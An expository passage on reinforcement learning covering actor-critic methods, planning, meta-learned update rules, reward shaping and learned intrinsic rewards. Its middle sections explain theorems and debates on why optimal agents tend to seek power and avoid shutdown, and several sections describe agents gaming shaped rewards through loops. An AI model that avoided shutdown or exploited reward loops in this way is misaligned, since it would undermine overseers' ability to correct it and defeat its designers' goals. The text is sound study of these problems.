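Barto, Sutton and Anderson demonstrated this arrangement in 1983 on a simulated cart with a pole hinged to the top. The learner pushed the cart left or right, and its only outside signal was a penalty when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. The push that caused a fall might have come long before it. The critic learned which positions tended to precede failure, so a push that moved the pole from a dangerous position to a safer one immediately produced a positive error. For example,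 with a discount factor of 0.9, moving from a position valued at −0.8 to one valued at −0.2 would produce an error of 0.62, even though the outside signal was 0.

Later versions often use a single neural network for both jobs. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* describes one that learned to uncover red tiles on a board of 49. It got 1 point for a red tile and 10 for the last red one, and lost 1 for a blue tile and 2 for choosing a tile it had already uncovered. Training raised or lowered the probability of each action according to its advantage, which is the return that followed minus the return the critic had predicted from that state. A return of 5 would make an action more likely if the critic had predicted 3, and less likely if it had predicted 8.

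### Looking ahead and scoring the last state

A planning agent also has a model of its world, which predicts the next state and reward for each action. It can use the model to try out sequences of actions before it takes any of them. It usually cannot search all the way to the end, so it looks a few steps ahead and gives the last state a learned value. The score of a plan that runs for n steps is

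Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

where the rewards come from the model and V is the learned estimate. If the agent looks one step ahead in the chest world, the 10 behind the key's score of 9 is the learned value of holding the key. If it looks two steps ahead, the 10 is the reward that the model predicts for opening the chest.

Samuel's checkers program already combined search with a scoring formula. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, combined search with a neural network that learned from games the program played against itself. The network suggested promising moves and estimated the result of the game from each position that the search reached. While Samuel's program learned to improve its piece advantage, AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result of the game, so it would give up its queen if the predicted result was better without it.

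### Telling the agent that the chest is empty

All three methods send the agent to the key while the chest is full, but they differ once somebody empties it and tells the agent.

The Q-learning agent cannot use what it was told. Its estimate of 9 for taking the key is a cached value, learned from past experience and stored without any record of why it is 9. This value falls only through extinction, so the agent makes four unrewarded trips before the estimate drops below the snack's 4.

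The actor-critic agent can be slower still. Suppose its actor takes the key 99% of the time. The critic's estimate for the start drops towards 0 over the next few episodes, and each drop comes with a negative error for taking the key. But the usual rule for adjusting an actor barely changes the probability of an action that is almost certain. Once the estimate reaches 0, taking the key and finding nothing produces no error. An error large enough to change the actor's behaviour then occurs only when the agent eats the snack, about once in a hundred episodes.

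A planner that looks two steps ahead can change its choice before it moves. If the chest's reward is set to 0 in the model, this planner gives the key a score of 0 and the snack a score of 4. A planner that looks only one step ahead still gives the key a score of 9, because its search stops at a state whose learned value is out of date. Similarly, if a chess program's rules were changed to count stalemate as a win, it would find any stalemate within reach of its search, but its network would still score more distant ones as draws.

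One remedy is for the agent to simulate the key and the chest many times in its corrected model and update its cached values before it acts. Sutton and Barto call this combination of planning and learning Dyna. Planning takes computation at every decision, though, and a wrong model produces wrong plans. They cite their interest in "inexpensive model-free methods" as a reason for what they included in their book.

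People seem to use both kinds of system. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* reviews brain-imaging studies that located activity related to each, along with circuits that may arbitrate between them. One proposal is that the brain relies more on whichever system currently gives the less uncertain estimate. Wolfe's chimpanzee Bula may have been planning when she lost interest in grapes and seized the yellow chip as soon as a rat appeared, but she could instead have learned a separate cached value for yellow chips that applied when she was frightened.

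The distinction is also less clear in networks with memory. The tile-uncovering agent received its previous action and reward as inputs, so its choices could respond to recent rewards without changes to its weights. An agent trained by a model-free rule may therefore learn a policy that adapts quickly. If its training included many reliable messages about empty chests, it might even learn to act on such a message.

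### Learning rules that nobody wrote

People designed all these methods. They chose what the agent should predict (the sum of its future rewards) and how it should correct the prediction. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer search for both, using agents in a set of toy environments. The search produced an alternative to value functions and a way of bootstrapping predictions. The resulting rule could also train agents to play Atari games reasonably well, although the search had not used any.

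*Disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises a much larger attempt that the same researchers published in *Nature*. A neural network called the meta-network, rather than a written formula, determines how each agent should change its policy and predictions after an experience. The meta-network starts out random. Many agents learn with it at the same time, each in its own environment, and the system then calculates how to adjust it so that the agents would have done better. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

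Some of the agents' predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, and the search determines what they predict. They came to track events moderately far ahead, such as large rewards and the agent's future policy entropy, which measures how evenly its choices will be spread among the available actions. A prediction of large rewards provides much of the information that a value would. It is less obvious why predicting entropy helps, since entropy is not a reward. Perhaps high predicted entropy indicates that the agent is approaching a point where it has not yet settled what to do.

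However, this search started with a form of value already built in. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes how an agent using the final version of the rule, Disco103, keeps an ordinary value estimate and corrects it by a temporal-difference error. The 2020 result is therefore better evidence that a search will arrive at something like value without having it built in.

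The team first discovered a rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games and tested it on two new collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which had not been used to train either rule. They report that the rules beat or competed with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that performance improved as they added more environments and made them more varied.

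The advantage did not carry over to a smaller test by Gaspard. He trained small networks on six tasks for 4 million steps each, giving them short lists of numbers instead of images. DQN had the higher average score on four of the six.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
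| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

The test used only five agents per method on each task, and the gap on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. The conditions were also very different from those that produced Disco103, in which large networks learned from images for much longer. Still, the test shows that a rule that performs best on large benchmarks need not be the best choice for a small problem.

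Luo found another reason to compare methods carefully. In one test, agents learned to catch a falling object, and then the left and right controls were swapped. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN. But DQN learns partly by replaying stored experience, and its store was full of episodes from before the swap. When Luo gave both methods stores of the same capacity, DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103, and emptying the store at the swap widened its lead. An agent in the chest world would have the same problem if it kept replaying old episodes in which the chest was full.

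### States that are useful for many different rewards

The key in the chest world is valuable because of one particular reward. Other states would be valuable under many different rewards, because they give the agent more options. For humans, the usual example is money. Similarly, a key that opened three chests would be useful whatever the agent's reward was, as long as one of the chests might contain it.

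Suppose each outcome has a reward drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose among three takes the best of them. The chance that all three rewards are below x is x³, so the largest is 3/4 on average. With n outcomes, the average is n/(n + 1). Every outcome has the same average reward, so the extra 1/4 comes entirely from having a choice.

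Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this idea into a measure that they call POWER. They imagine many reward functions, work out the best return an agent could get from a state under each one, and take the average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts a lifetime total into an amount per step. If the agent goes to an outcome with reward r and stays there, its later rewards add up to γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives r. With the uniform rewards above, a state that leads to one permanent outcome has a POWER of 1/2, and a state that leads to a choice of three permanent outcomes has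 a POWER of 3/4.

An agent's POWER also depends on whether it can stay in a state. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that can move between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3. In another part of the same world, the agent can stay in only one of the two states and must leave the other after one step. Its POWER there is about 0.59 with a discount factor of 0.9, because when the better reward is in the state it must leave, it can collect that reward only every other step.

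POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one included rewards shutting down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by swapping rewards among states instead of choosing one distribution. Suppose one door leads an agent to permanent shutdown, and another leads to a choice of three other permanent outcomes. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the second door is better in the other 18.

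The theorem for a choice between two actions has two main conditions. First, a relabelling that swaps states in pairs must turn every pattern of future visits that the smaller option allows into one that the larger option allows. Second, the agent must have no other way to reach the states that either action opens up. If both conditions hold, then at every discount factor, the larger option is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the smaller one.

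The first condition covers timing as well as destinations. If the three outcomes were one step further away than shutdown and the discount factor were 0.5, a choice among them would be worth only 0.375 on average, against 0.5 for shutdown. Turner and colleagues call these symmetries hard to satisfy. Their second result covers many more cases. It applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, where only the states the agent ends up in matter, regardless of delays along the way. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make staying alive better than being caught, even those unrelated to the game's score, because being caught leaves only one final screen.

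A state with more POWER is not always optimal for more reward functions. POWER is an average, so a few reward functions that give a state very high value can raise its POWER. Turner and colleagues include an example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

### Do the theorems apply to real agents?

These results concern optimal policies, and no agent in a complicated world has one. The best policy for such a world might depend on more information than any trained network could hold. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states, and that most real tasks also hide part of the state from the agent. They expect the main conclusions to carry over but have not proved it. Their expectation seems plausible for simple choices, since an agent does not have to be perfect to notice that being shut down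 will prevent it from getting something.

The distribution of rewards is a harder problem. Counting every arrangement equally would make sense if somebody assigned rewards to states at random, but designers choose rewards for a purpose. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent acts on the values it has, so the behaviour of agents with rearranged values is little evidence of how it will behave. The natural response is that training could easily have produced one of those other agents, but Thorstad thinks this claim is hard to assess. Turner and colleagues had already conceded that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warned that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

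In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals consistent with what an agent did in training. Training leaves the rewards of unvisited states undetermined. Suppose the agent can shut down or carry on in a new situation, and one of the goals consistent with training makes shutdown the best choice. If the agent could instead keep returning to some other state, shutdown must have the higher reward of the two, because the agent collects it only once. Swapping the two rewards gives a goal under which the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly, so it should avoid shutdown. With n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine states.

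Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions the argument needs. Training must give the agent a goal, and every goal compatible with its training must be equally likely. Rewards must not be negative, the discount factor must be high, and the agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it knew in training. The weakest assumption is that compatible goals are equally likely. It treats the training process, rather than the designer, as choosing at random, and nobody has shown that training works this way.

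Thorstad's Dreamland example shows another problem with counting. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. By the logic of the theorem, most reward functions should now send the agent to Dreamland. In the four-outcome example, replacing shutdown with four slightly different versions of it makes seven outcomes, and the shutdown door becomes the better choice in 4/7 of the arrangements instead of 1/4.

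One could answer that a sensible agent would see hardly any difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another. That implies the number of states is not what matters, so anyone making the argument has to specify which differences an agent will care about. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive a probability from the theorem. It doesn't affect the more modest point that an agent with a particular goal has a reason to avoid shutdown whenever it could achieve more of that goal by continuing.

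Thorstad also asks how much power an agent would seek, and what it would give up to get it. Money helps him with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. POWER measures an agent's ability to achieve its own goals, which could include benefiting humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand when seeking POWER takes it away from anyone else.

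The small example partly supports Thorstad's doubts about degree. Going from one outcome to three raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from ten to twenty raises it only from 0.91 to 0.95, so an agent with plenty of options would give up only a little reward to get more. This assumes that no outcome has a reward above 1. If a few outcomes could have vastly larger rewards than the rest, it might be worth giving up a lot to reach them.

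*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but objects that existing theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards. It reaches similar conclusions in a more general framework, and argues that such results are more likely to predict agents' behaviour if they have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

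## When does it help to reward the steps towards a goal?

Picking up the key earns no reward, so the agent in the chest world comes to value it only after opening the chest a few times. In a larger world it might never open the chest. Suppose the chest stands at the end of a corridor of twenty steps, and at each step one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the beginning. An agent that knows nothing chooses at random, so only about one attempt in a million succeeds, and reaching the chest takes about 2.1 million steps on average. Until then every temporal-difference error is 0, so the agent learns nothing.

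Rewarding each step along the corridor would let the agent learn from its first lucky move. In this method, called reward shaping, designers add an extra reward to the task's own reward during training, but still judge the agent by the task's reward alone. The agent maximises the sum of the two, so the extra reward can lead it away from the task.

### An agent that keeps dropping the key

Suppose the agent in the small world with one key and one chest can also put the key down, which takes it back to the start. To encourage the agent, the designer gives it a bonus b every time it picks up the key.

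Count from the first pick-up. An agent that goes on to open the chest earns b at once and 10 a step later, so its return is b + 0.9 × 10 = b + 9. An agent that drops the key and picks it up again for ever earns b every second step, and each bonus counts 0.81 times as much as the one before. Its return is

b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b/(1 − 0.81) = b/0.19

| Bonus | Opening the chest | Looping for ever |
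|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.26 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.53 |
| 3 | 12 | 15.79 |

The two returns are equal when b is about 2.11. Above that, the best policy never opens the chest. A better learning algorithm would not help, because looping earns more of the reward that the agent is maximising. In 1998, an agent riding a simulated bicycle likewise rode in circles to collect a reward for progress.

The designer could make the bonus smaller, but the safe size depends on what the chest holds and how far the agent looks ahead. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the limit from 2.11 to about 0.2. Giving the bonus only once would remove the loop, but it could still change the agent's choices. If the chest held 4, taking the key would be worth 3.6, so the agent should eat the snack, which gives the same 4 sooner. A single bonus of 1 raises the return from taking the key to 4.6, so the agent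 goes to the chest instead.

### Charging for lost progress

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general solution in 1999, which is to charge the agent for progress it gives up. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews their theorem and what later work has added to it. The designer attaches a score, called a potential and written Φ(s), to each state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

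F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If holding the key has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, picking up the key earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Putting it down earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as −0.9 because it comes one step later, so the loop earns nothing overall. Opening the chest also returns the potential to 0, so it earns 10 − 1 = 9. Counted from the pick-up, the whole trip returns 0.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9, the same as without shaping.

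The same cancellation happens on every path. Over the first steps of any path, the shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)) + γ(γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)) + γ²(γΦ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)) + …

The term γΦ(S₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as do all the later potentials except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(Sₜ) − Φ(S₀) remains, where Sₜ is the state reached at step T. If the agent continues forever, the first term shrinks to 0 because γ is below 1. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, −Φ(S₀), so the ranking of the policies stays the same, including which one is best.

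Temporal-difference errors cancel in the same way because the shaping reward has the same form as the conditioned part of the error, γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ), with the designer's potential in place of the agent's learned value. In effect, the designer gives the agent a secondary reinforcer that it would otherwise have to learn.

Bahrpeyma points out that a safe shaping reward can still be positive for single steps of a loop. In the chest world, for example, a potential of −15.79 at the start and −14.21 while holding the key gives exactly 3 for every pick-up and nothing for a drop, which is the bonus that made looping better in the table. But the end of the episode has a potential of 0, so opening the chest now earns an extra 14.21. Looping for ever still returns 15.79, while opening the chest returns 3 + 0.9 × 24.21 = 24.79, which is 9 more. The original bonus failed because finishing the task ended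 the agent's future bonuses without making up for them.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a designer can assume nothing about the task's rewards or about where actions lead, the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policies are adding potential-based rewards and multiplying the task's reward by a positive number. A designer who knows more about the task may be able to use other rewards safely. In the chest world, for example, a plain bonus of 2 is safe, but only because the chest holds 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

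### What the proof assumes

The potentials must be bounded, or the leftover term might not shrink to 0. In a task that ends, the final state needs a potential of 0, because no later step would cancel a nonzero one. Suppose the designer gave the end state after the snack a potential of 6. Eating the snack would then earn 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, which is more than the 9 from the chest. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the last state also needs a potential of 0 when a designer cuts off a training episode after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, an agent holding the key at that moment would keep its 0.9.

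The discount factor in the formula also has to match the agent's own. If the designer left it out and gave the key a potential of P, the agent would gain P on picking it up and lose P a step later, a loss it would discount to 0.9P. The agent would therefore gain 0.1P on each lap, and with P above about 21 it would loop again.

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change during training without breaking the cancellation, as long as each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. Each step then subtracts exactly what the previous one added. Agents that learn from stored experience can easily break this rule. Bahrpeyma explains that the cancellation fails if an agent recomputes the second half of an old shaping reward with the current potential but keeps the first half as recorded. Recomputing both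 halves with the same potential avoids this, but the reward function then changes slightly each time the potential does.

### How much does a good potential speed up learning?

The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy, which is true of useless potentials as well as useful ones. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a learner that keeps a table of action values, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on behaviour as raising each action's initial estimate by the potential of its state. In the chest world, a potential of 1 for holding the key works like an initial guess that holding the key is worth 1. Experience gradually corrects the guess, so a bad one slows learning but does no lasting harm. This equivalence may not hold for neural networks, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their estimates.

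If a potential is a guess at value, the best guess should be the true value. Without the new drop action, the true values were 9 at the start and 10 with the key, and adding the action changes neither. Using them as potentials gives the following rewards:

- taking the key: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- opening the chest: 10 + 0 − 10 = 0
- eating the snack: 4 + 0 − 9 = −5
- dropping the key: 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9

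Every best action earns a reward of exactly 0 and every mistake earns less, so the agent can recognise a mistake from a single reward without waiting for the chest's value to propagate back to earlier actions. If the agent eats the snack first, with a step size of 0.5 and estimates that begin at 0, its estimate for the snack falls to −2.5 and it tries the key next. Without shaping, it needed three trips to the chest before it preferred the key.

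The starting estimates matter a good deal. If they all began at −10, eating the snack would raise its estimate to −7.5, and the agent would keep eating snacks because everything else still looked worse. Müller and Kudenko observed this kind of failure in a 25-by-25 grid that an agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. They used the true values as potentials. When all estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but still wandered somewhat, because an untried action looked as good as one it had found to be right. Starting the estimates slightly below 0 fixed that.

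One proposal is to shift all the potentials by a constant, because changing the initial estimates is awkward in a neural network. But the potential at the end of an episode has to stay at 0, so the shift makes every ending look better or worse than it should early in training. This is a drawback in tasks where the goal is to reach one particular ending.

A designer who already knew the true values would not need to train the agent, so *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a scale, as the potential. On 40 Atari games this sped up learning over 10 million steps, and a scale of about 2 did best overall. The paper's proof that learning converges does not cover that scale, because it applies only to scales below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.05 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and can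 never exceed 1. The game-by-game comparison favors the method, because it compares ordinary learning with the best of six scales for each game, with five runs at each scale.

### When should the reward differ from the goal?

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best for the task. This helps little if the agent will never reach the best policy, because its life is too short or it cannot see enough of the world. Such an agent may do better with a reward that permanently changes what it pursues. Singh and colleagues tested this in two small simulated worlds by searching for the reward function under which a learning agent achieves the highest fitness.

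The first was a grid of 36 squares with a box in each of two corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it at the next step. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness. The agent learned by Q-learning, and its reward could depend only on whether it was hungry and the state of the boxes. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 such reward functions and averaged the results over 200 environments, with the boxes in different corners.

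In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. The best reward function gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on how many boxes were open, and −0.05 for most hungry states. But a hungry agent lost only 0.01 when a box was half-open, so opening a box reduced the penalty even when the box was empty. The agent therefore opened boxes during the first half, and had learned the way to both by the time food appeared. In the other version, the boxes held food from the beginning, and a hungry agent received a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when it had just opened a box.

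Agents with the best reward function that depended on eating alone usually stayed by one box and waited for it to close, while agents with the best reward function overall ran back and forth and ate from both. Some of the other 54,000 functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents spent so much time opening boxes that they neglected to eat. A reward for a step towards a goal has to be the right size, and here the search could find that size because it ranked reward functions by the number of meals eaten.

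The second world had three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when standing on its square. It planned with a learned model that treated its current observation as the whole state, so it could not remember which corridors it had just checked. Its reward was a weighted sum of a reward for eating and a reward for taking an action it had not taken recently in that place.

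| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best mixture | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded for eating got stuck because its model predicted food where it had found food before. The best mixture of rewards weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. The reward for novelty kept the agent moving between corridors, which made up for its lack of memory.

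The search included the reward for eating, so the best reward function it found had to do at least as well. The size of the gap is more interesting, though part of it comes from how badly the planner failed when rewarded only for eating. Random movement is a better comparison, and an agent with the best mixture of rewards still ate nearly seven times as many worms as one that moved at random. The world had only nine squares, and Singh and colleagues chose the novelty measure because they expected it to help. The experiment shows that a limited agent can gain a lot from a reward for something other than the goal, but it is poor evidence of how often a designer would find such a reward without a search.

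They argue that potential-based shaping could not have produced either result, because its influence fades as the agent learns. In the world with late food, the agent would have learned that the boxes were empty and stopped opening them before the food arrived. In the world of worms, the agent had to explore all its life.

They explain why animals enjoy play and exploration in the same way. Reproductive success comes too late and too rarely for an animal to learn much from it, so evolution builds in rewards for things that have led to it across many environments. Each animal uses secondary reinforcement to learn what varies between environments, such as which corners hold the boxes. On this view, food, play and even sex are only predictors of reproductive success, and they differ in how directly they lead to it.

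The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, cited by Singh and colleagues, argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better if it cared only about its number of descendants. Real animals lack that understanding, so rewards for eating and sex help them. By the same reasoning, a more capable learner should need fewer rewards for intermediate steps, and could be held back by rewards that help a weaker one.

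### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Trying 54,000 reward functions one at a time is possible only in tiny worlds. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) replaced the list with a neural network that computes a reward from everything that has happened in the agent's life. The agent starts each life with a random policy, and only the reward network carries over from the previous life. The agent learns from the network's rewards alone. The system then calculates how a small change to the network would have altered that learning, and adjusts the network to raise the task reward that the agent collects over its whole life.

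One of their tests, Key-Box, is similar to the chest world. The agent must pick up a key, which gives no reward, before it can open one of three boxes. The key, the boxes and the agent start each episode in random places, so there are more than 3 billion possible states. Agents that learned from the task reward alone did not learn to open any box. Agents that learned from the trained network's reward came close to the best possible exploration, because the network had learned that every box needs the key.

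The networks also learned when a behaviour should stop. In a set of rooms with a hidden goal, the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then encouraged it to return there, whereas a standard novelty bonus kept drawing it away. In another task, two objects swapped their rewards every 250 episodes. The network began to penalise the agent's habitual choice a few episodes before the swap, so the habit had weakened by the time the rewards changed.

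These comparisons gave the learned reward an advantage, because it had been trained over many lives and the ordinary agents had learned only from their own. A fairer comparison is with methods that carry over a policy from earlier lives. One of these, RL², learned faster than agents using the learned reward. But when Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's controls, swapping left with right and up with down, the transferred policies did poorly. The learned reward still worked because it depended on where the agent ended up, not on which action took it there. A reward for a step towards a goal can therefore stay useful when the agent needs different actions to reach that step. The learned reward also helped agents with extra diagonal moves, and Q-learning agents, although it had been trained only with actor-critic agents.

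### When the source of reward goes away

A child's good behaviour is prone to extinction if it depends on praise, because the praise stops whenever the parent leaves the room. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) suggest in *Value Internalization* that the learner builds a model of the praise and uses it to reward itself.

One study simulated agents on a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. A simulated caregiver gave each agent a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square, and every step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left. An ordinary agent then received only penalties and soon stopped going to the green square. A second agent had used the first 6,000 episodes to train a neural network to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. After the caregiver left, this agent used the network's predictions as its reward and kept reaching the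 square with no measurable loss in performance.

The network predicts only the next reward, not the sum of all later ones. It is therefore not a value function, and an agent that learns from its predictions does not count the same future reward twice. The agent can also use these predictions to learn in situations the caregiver never saw. Agents trained with one obstacle then learned grids with five, using only their own predicted rewards. They did better than agents whose learning had stopped when the caregiver left, and about as well as agents that still had the caregiver's real rewards.

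Whether rewarding the steps helps depends on how accurate the predictions are. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained another network on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's predicted reward rose while it reached the green square less and less often. It had found loops that the network scored highly. The penalty for a forward step is only 0.045, so a prediction that is too high by slightly more than that makes the step worth taking for its own sake.

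If the caregiver had been present, the agent would have gone round the loop, received no reward and changed its behaviour. The internal model removes this correction by design. Minsky warned of the same problem in a machine that had learned to do without its Trainer.

### Searching for rewards with language models

Recent work has revived the search for reward functions, using language models to produce the candidates. A language model writes a reward function as code, a learning agent trains on it, and the language model revises the code based on the results. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) states the problem in almost the same terms as Singh and colleagues. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the attempts as a tree, so the language model can return to a promising earlier version and improve it in a different direction. It reports good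 results on a range of control tasks, but every candidate still requires a full round of training, which makes the method slow and computationally demanding.

Other work keeps the task's reward and searches only for what to add. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as two nested problems. The agent maximises the task reward plus an extra reward, and an outer process adjusts the extra reward so that the resulting policy does well on the task reward alone. If several policies maximise this total but earn different task rewards, the outer process needs a further rule for deciding which policy to count. In the chest world with a bonus of 2.11, for example, looping and opening the chest earn the same total, so the bonus does not determine whether the trained agent will ever open the chest.

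A reward chosen in this way may also suit only the environments used in the search. For example, an agent rewarded for opening boxes will keep opening them in an environment where food grows on trees instead. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by choosing the shaping reward based on the trained policy's score on a separate validation test.

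All these methods can safely reward steps towards a goal because something outside the agent keeps measuring whether the agent reaches it. The search over boxes counted meals, so it rejected the agents that didn't eat. If it had counted open boxes, it would have selected those agents.

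## What goes wrong when a means is rewarded as if it were the end?

Counting open boxes as meals is reward-value conflation, which means rewarding a state for the future reward it leads to. An open box is valuable because a meal may follow. If the designer turns some of that value into reward, the agent collects it at every step the box stays open, whether or not it ever eats.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a small world in which even slight conflation of means and ends makes a perfectly competent agent do as badly as possible. The paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026.

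### A long wait, a small cost and a prize

The world has three states: the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. At each step the agent can try to move on or stay. An attempt to move on from the common state succeeds with only a small probability, ε. Moving on from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large number, M, at the terminal goal.

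The agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, with no discounting. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at each goal. A round therefore takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, which gives 19/102, or about 0.19 per step, the best any policy can do. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1 per step.

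Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a proxy reward of 1 instead of −1 and gets everything else right. Staying there earns a proxy reward of 1 per step. Moving on earns 1 + 20 = 21 per round, but a round takes 102 steps, so the average is only about 0.21 per step. The agent therefore stays, even though the terminal goal's reward is twenty times as large, and its true reward is −1 at every step from then on.

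### How much conflation does it take?

Measuring conflation requires a value for each state, but without discounting, the sum of future rewards grows without limit. Marklund and colleagues therefore use relative value, written V\*, which is the total amount by which future rewards exceed the long-run average under the best policy. Only differences between states matter, so the common state can be given a relative value of 0. The instrumental goal then has a relative value of 18.6, because an agent that starts there skips 100 steps of waiting, each worth the average reward of 0.186. The terminal goal has a relative value of 19.8, its reward of 20 minus the average reward for one step.

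A proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with value to degree β if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV\*

for some positive number c, some number k, and a β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which does not change which policy has the highest average. A β of 1 means that the designer has replaced the reward with value altogether. With a β of 0.1, the mixture looks like this:

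| State | True reward | Relative value | Mixture, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The terminal goal's reward hardly changes, because its value is close to its reward. The instrumental goal's reward goes from slightly negative to slightly positive, which is enough to keep the agent there. The proxy reward of 1 in the example above corresponds to a β of about 0.10.

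The threshold is lower than that. Write p for the proxy reward at the instrumental goal and q for the proxy reward at the terminal goal. Staying beats moving on if p is greater than (p + q)/102, which is the same as 101p > q. In terms of β, p is −1 + 19.63β and q is 20 − 0.19β. Putting these in gives

101(−1 + 19.63β) > 20 − 0.19β

and so β must exceed 121/1983, or about 0.061.

The result depends heavily on how long the agent has to wait. If ε is 1/15 instead of 0.01, a round takes only 17 steps. The agent then earns more than 1 per step in proxy reward by moving on, so a proxy reward of 1 at the instrumental goal no longer changes its behaviour.

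| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 1/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a round | 102 steps | 17 steps |
| True average of the best policy | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| Proxy average for moving on, if the instrumental goal pays 1 | 0.21 | 1.24 |
| Proxy reward above which the agent stays | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| β above which the agent stays | 0.061 | 0.126 |

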